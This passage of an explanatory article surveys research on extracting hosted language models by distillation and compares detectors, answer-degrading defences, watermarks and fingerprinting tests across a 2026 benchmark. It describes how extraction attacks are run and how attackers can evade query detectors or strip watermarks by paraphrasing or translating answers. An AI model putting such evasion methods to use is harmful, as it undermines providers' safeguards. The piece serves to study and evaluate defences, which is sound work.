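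Some defences change the answers themselves. Libon and colleagues describe leaked Claude Code source code showing that Anthropic's API could silently add made-up tool definitions to a session, so that anyone training on the transcript would learn from false material. The US agencies recommend a broader approach, in which providers "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. If a provider flags an honest customer by mistake, the customer can see an error message and complain about it, but may never find out about subtly worse answers.

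Outside testers are particularly likely to attract suspicion. The membership test on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini and Claude took about 240,000 repetitive requests per model, more than the whole DeepSeek campaign in Anthropic's report. If a provider altered its answers to such traffic, the researchers would be scoring text that the model would not normally have written, and they could not tell from the output.

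## Comparing extraction attacks and defences under equal conditions

A provider's traffic records can't show how much a student model learned. Researchers can measure this by running both the target and the student themselves, and many have done so with open models. But their results are hard to compare because they each choose their own target, student, questions and number of queries. They also measure success differently, whether by the student's score in maths, how closely its answers resemble the target's, or whether a hidden mark in the target's answers reappears in the student's.

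The same defence can look strong or weak depending on the test set-up. Antidistillation sampling makes the target model favour words that should be bad for a student model to learn from. Libon and colleagues tested it with the same models and maths problems as the original paper. Their estimate of the damage to the student fell from about 40% to a few per cent when they allowed the attacker more queries. With one additional API feature, the student recovered almost completely.

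In October 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared six attacks and ten defences in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, holding such conditions fixed. In the attack comparison, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct stood in for the hosted target, and the attacker saw only its text output. Every student began as the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The defence tests used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. Each attack could send 1,000 queries, and four of the six drew them from the same pool, 80% of which came from real users' requests to chatbots.

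SeqKD, the simplest attack, fine-tunes the student on the target's answers. Model Leeching keeps only the bare answer from each response, and QEDKS generates its own questions, including follow-ups. LoRD, SODA and GAD also use the student's own answers during training.

### How the ranking changes with the measure

The benchmark reports three results for each student. Accuracy is the average score on six tests of knowledge, common sense and maths. Resemblance is how similar the student's answers are to the target's on 3,000 open-ended prompts, measured by BERTScore, which is 1 for identical texts and around 0 for unrelated ones. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in an answer that repeat earlier ones.

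| Attack | Accuracy | Resemblance | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| SeqKD | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

A different method does best on each measure. Model Leeching nearly matches the highest accuracy but resembles the target model least, probably because its student learned to give answers without explanation. That student might be usable as a product, but not as a faithful copy. GAD has the lowest average accuracy and produces the most repetitive text, but it scores highest on grade-school maths.

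The top three accuracies differ by 0.07 points, which is too little to rank them. The paper also reports a second SeqKD student trained on unprotected answers, apparently with the same models and budget, that reached 58.3% accuracy instead of 61.1%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so readers should be cautious about any gap of two or three points.

### Why a student needs its own starting point

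A student can get a high final score without having learned much from the target. In a hypothetical example, the target scores 80% on a test, and two attackers distil it into different students.

| Student | Before | After | Gain | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 72% | 2 points | 20% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 30 points | 60% |

The last column is

(after − before) / (target − before).

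Student A has the higher final score, but it could already do nearly everything it can do now. Even student B's gain may come partly from practice, and only a comparison with a control student could show how much.

The choice of yardstick can also reverse a verdict on a defence. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, designed a defence against distillers who use many accounts. The provider coordinates the random choices behind its answers, so that similar questions from different accounts tend to get similar answers. Each customer still gets normal answers, but a distiller with hundreds of accounts collects less variety. The results on grade-school maths include the untrained students:

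| Student | Untrained | Distilled, no defence | Distilled, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |

The defence reduced the DeepSeek student's final score more than the Llama student's (18% compared with 15%), but it removed a smaller share of what DeepSeek had gained from distillation (26% compared with 36%).

Liu and colleagues don't give the untrained student's accuracy, but their test of different query budgets offers a clue.

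| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| SODA | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% |

Increasing the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 never raised accuracy by more than 0.6 points. SeqKD updates the student's weights once for every 32 examples, so 100 queries allow only three or four updates. The most likely explanation is that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could already score about 60% before the attack. At 10,000 queries, the SeqKD student's resemblance to the target fell to 0.139 and its repetition rose to 0.464, which looks more like a problem with the training than a limit on what a student can learn from 10,000 answers.

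This matters for the defences too. If a student gained almost nothing, a defence had almost nothing to prevent.

### Four kinds of defence and their measures

The ten defences have four different aims, so Liu and colleagues measure each kind separately.

| Defence | When the provider acts | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting suspicious queries | Before the target answers | It flags batches of attack queries but not ordinary ones |
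| Making answers less useful for training | While the target answers | The student does worse than one trained on unaltered answers |
| Marking answers | While the target answers, then again once a student exists | The mark appears in students trained on marked answers and not in others |
| Checking a suspect's descent | Once a student exists | Extracted students resemble the target more than unrelated models do |

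A single score combining how well a defence marks the student model and how much it degrades it would make little sense, because a watermark can work perfectly without making the student any worse, and a defence that ruins the student may leave no evidence of who trained it.

### Spotting suspicious queries

One of the three detectors in the benchmark uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. It represents the meaning of each query as a list of numbers and calculates

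D = average similarity within the batch + average similarity within ordinary traffic − 2 × average similarity between the two.

For an ordinary batch, the three averages are about equal and D is near zero. If the averages are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, D is 0.4. The detector raises an alarm when D is higher than in 95% of comparisons between two ordinary batches, so it needs no examples of attacks.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, June 2026) reports tests of this method on 14 pairings of attack queries with ordinary ones, in windows of 1,500 queries. The detector flagged every window that contained only attack queries and 0.3% of those that contained none. It flagged 93.7% of windows when attack queries made up a tenth of the traffic, and 59.0% when they made up a twentieth.

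In the October benchmark, which shares two authors with the June paper, the same method caught all 20 batches of 50 queries from QEDKS but none of the 20 from SeqKD. Smaller batches may explain part of the difference from the June results, but in June the detector still caught nearly all pure attack traffic in windows of 100.

The choice of queries probably matters more. Many of the June attacks used text from Wikipedia, while the ordinary queries included film reviews and news. SeqKD's queries came mostly from real chatbot users and so looked like ordinary traffic. The detector responds to unusual subjects or wording, much as membership tests on WikiMIA could respond to dates. A customer with an unusual but legitimate project could therefore trigger it.

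The October false alarm rates are also very uncertain, because they are based on four ordinary batches. A result of 0 false alarms in 4 batches is compatible with a true rate of about 50%.

A provider also needs clean past traffic to calibrate the detector. When Liu, Guo and Dong let attack queries make up 5% of the supposedly ordinary reference traffic, the detector flagged 62.7% of benign windows. When attackers tried to evade the detector, detection in the hardest mixed traffic fell from 84% to 70% at worst, but their student models also lost about nine points of accuracy.

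### Making answers less useful for training

Three defences in the benchmark alter the answers. ADS steers the choice of words, DOGe retrains part of the target, and Trace Rewriting has a model rewrite each finished answer. The table gives the change in the student's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same attack on unaltered answers.

| Attack | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
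| SeqKD | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| QEDKS | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| SODA | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Only Trace Rewriting lowered accuracy under all three attacks, by less than one point each time. ADS had a clear effect on one attack and little effect on the others.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) had reached a similar conclusion in March with ten times as many prompts. The target was Qwen3-14B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jiang tried nine defence settings, which paraphrased the target's answers, replaced some with wrong ones, cut them short or removed the reasoning. In 26 of the 27 results (nine settings on three tests), the student's score was between 93% and 103% of that of a student trained without the defence.

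The exception was maths after the defence removed the reasoning. The student's score fell from 67.8% to 31.4%, which fits OpenAI's finding that students learn more from exact reasoning than from summaries. But the share of correct answers that customers would receive from the target fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, so honest customers would lose more than the distiller. Replacing 30% of the answers with wrong ones also hurt the target more than the student. The target lost nearly a quarter of its maths score, while the student lost only 1.2 points.

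Jiang doesn't report the untrained student's scores either, so the 67.8% doesn't show how much maths the student learned from the target.

Both studies tested these defences on attackers who used the altered answers as received. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compared such an attacker with one who adapts to the defence. Without a defence, the student model reached about 57% on grade-school maths. ADS reduced this to 34% for the passive attacker but only to 52% for the adaptive one. It also made the target take nearly three times as long to generate answers and lowered the target's own accuracy by about five points, so the provider's customers lost about as much accuracy as the adaptive attacker's student did.

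Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that some defences that look effective right after distillation fail once the attacker continues training with reinforcement learning. Other defences may be more robust. The defence in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) alters the style of the target model's reasoning, and simple paraphrasing did not restore the student model's performance.

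### Marks that a student inherits

The defences that mark answers apply the kind of watermark that authors can put in their texts to the target's output. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, favour the secret "green" tokens that a student is most likely to pick up. If γ is the share of green tokens expected by chance and g is their share among n tokens from the student, a cautious p-value is

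p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

When half the vocabulary is marked green (γ = 0.5), a 1,000-token sample with 55% green tokens gives a p-value of about 0.007, while one with 51% gives 0.82. In the maths experiments, the method reached a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary watermark at the same answer quality.

In the benchmark, the same watermark left no usable trace under any of the three attacks, and its best p-value was about 0.88. A second watermark, GINSEW, gave effectively no signal, with readings below 10⁻¹⁹ for every student model.

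The third, called Radioactivity, shows why the test needs a control. After the QEDKS attack, the p-value was 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for the student trained on marked answers and 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ for the student trained on unmarked answers, so something other than the mark had set off the test. A provider that checked only the suspect would not have known this, and the result would have looked like overwhelming proof.

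Other experiments show that students can inherit marks. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the detector flagged text from students trained on 40,000 marked outputs about 80% of the time, compared with about 1% for students trained on unmarked outputs.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, trained 1,200 student models on watermarked reasoning and ranked the provider's real key against 999 decoys. The p-value is the share of the 1,000 keys that score at least as high as the real one, so the test relies on a random draw, as a canary test does. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test identified 79% of the students, while the best earlier test identified 29%. With the hardest watermark setting to detect, the figures were 45% and 1.3%.

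Chang and colleagues also suggest that the benchmark's poor results may be due to its low LoRA rank, the setting that determines how many weights the student trains during fine-tuning. The benchmark used rank 16. At that rank, their own test detected only 16% of students at a 1% false positive rate, compared with all of them at rank 512. But *WoE Wrote It?* also used rank 16, so the amount of marked text and the type of mark probably matter too. Detection was no better than chance when at most 10% of the training examples carried the mark, and it worked poorly when the auditor asked about a subject the student hadn't trained on.

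The benchmark also tested attackers who rewrite marked answers before training on them. For the Radioactivity mark, paraphrasing raised the p-value from 0.31 to 0.53, and translating the answers into another language and back raised it to 0.80. The students' accuracy fell by 2.0 and 9.4 points respectively, and their resemblance to the target fell by more than half. But the p-value of 0.31 before rewriting was already no evidence of a mark, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewriting can hide a mark that works.

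### Checking a suspect's descent

The remaining defence, DuFFin, leaves the target's answers unchanged and tests a suspect model by giving both models the same 508 multiple-choice questions and counting how often they agree. Liu and colleagues compared three extracted students with four models that had not been trained on the target's answers.

| Model | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (control) | 70.5% |
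| Qwen2-7B-Instruct (control) | 54.7% |
| QEDKS student | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (control) | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the untrained student (control) | 27.8% |
| SODA student | 25.4% |
| SeqKD student | 25.2% |

The student scored higher than the control in only two of the 12 student-control pairs, so the AUC is 0.167, far worse than guessing. Part of the problem is that two of the controls are chat models from the target's maker, so they may agree with the target because of similar training.

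The table also includes the untrained student, which the accuracy results leave out. The SeqKD and SODA students agreed with the target slightly less than the untrained student they started from. By this measure, two of the three attacks had extracted nothing, so no test could be expected to show that their students descended from the target.

### From stand-ins to commercial services

Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges, which is 16,000 times the benchmark's usual budget. The smallest of the three campaigns used about 150,000, or 15 times the benchmark's largest budget. More data should help a competent attacker, but the 40,000-output experiment suggests that it may also help a provider that marks its answers.

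Suspicious queries would be harder to detect on a real service. If 16 million exchanges arrived over 100 days at a service with a billion requests a day, they would make up 0.016% of the traffic, and the June detector already performed poorly at 5%. A provider would first have to work out which accounts belong together, as Anthropic says it did from payment details and timing.

The benchmark also leaves out much of what attackers in the reported campaigns wanted. Its accuracy tests don't cover programming or agentic tasks, and its targets are older chat models that don't produce the long reasoning of current commercial ones. The ten defences don't include hiding that reasoning, which providers do in practice. Allouah and colleagues came closer to testing this by training student models on reasoning summaries from commercial models, and the students still gained some ability.

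The student models are another weak point. An attacker with a company's resources could train all the weights of a much larger model, instead of a small set of added weights on one with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Such a student might learn more from the target and also inherit more of its watermark. Chang and colleagues report that Claude models released since August 2026 watermark their text, so this already matters in practice.

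One advantage of a stand-in over a hosted model is that researchers can switch off its watermark and train a second student on the unmarked answers. Doing this revealed the false alarm with QEDKS. On a commercial service, only the provider can switch off the watermark.
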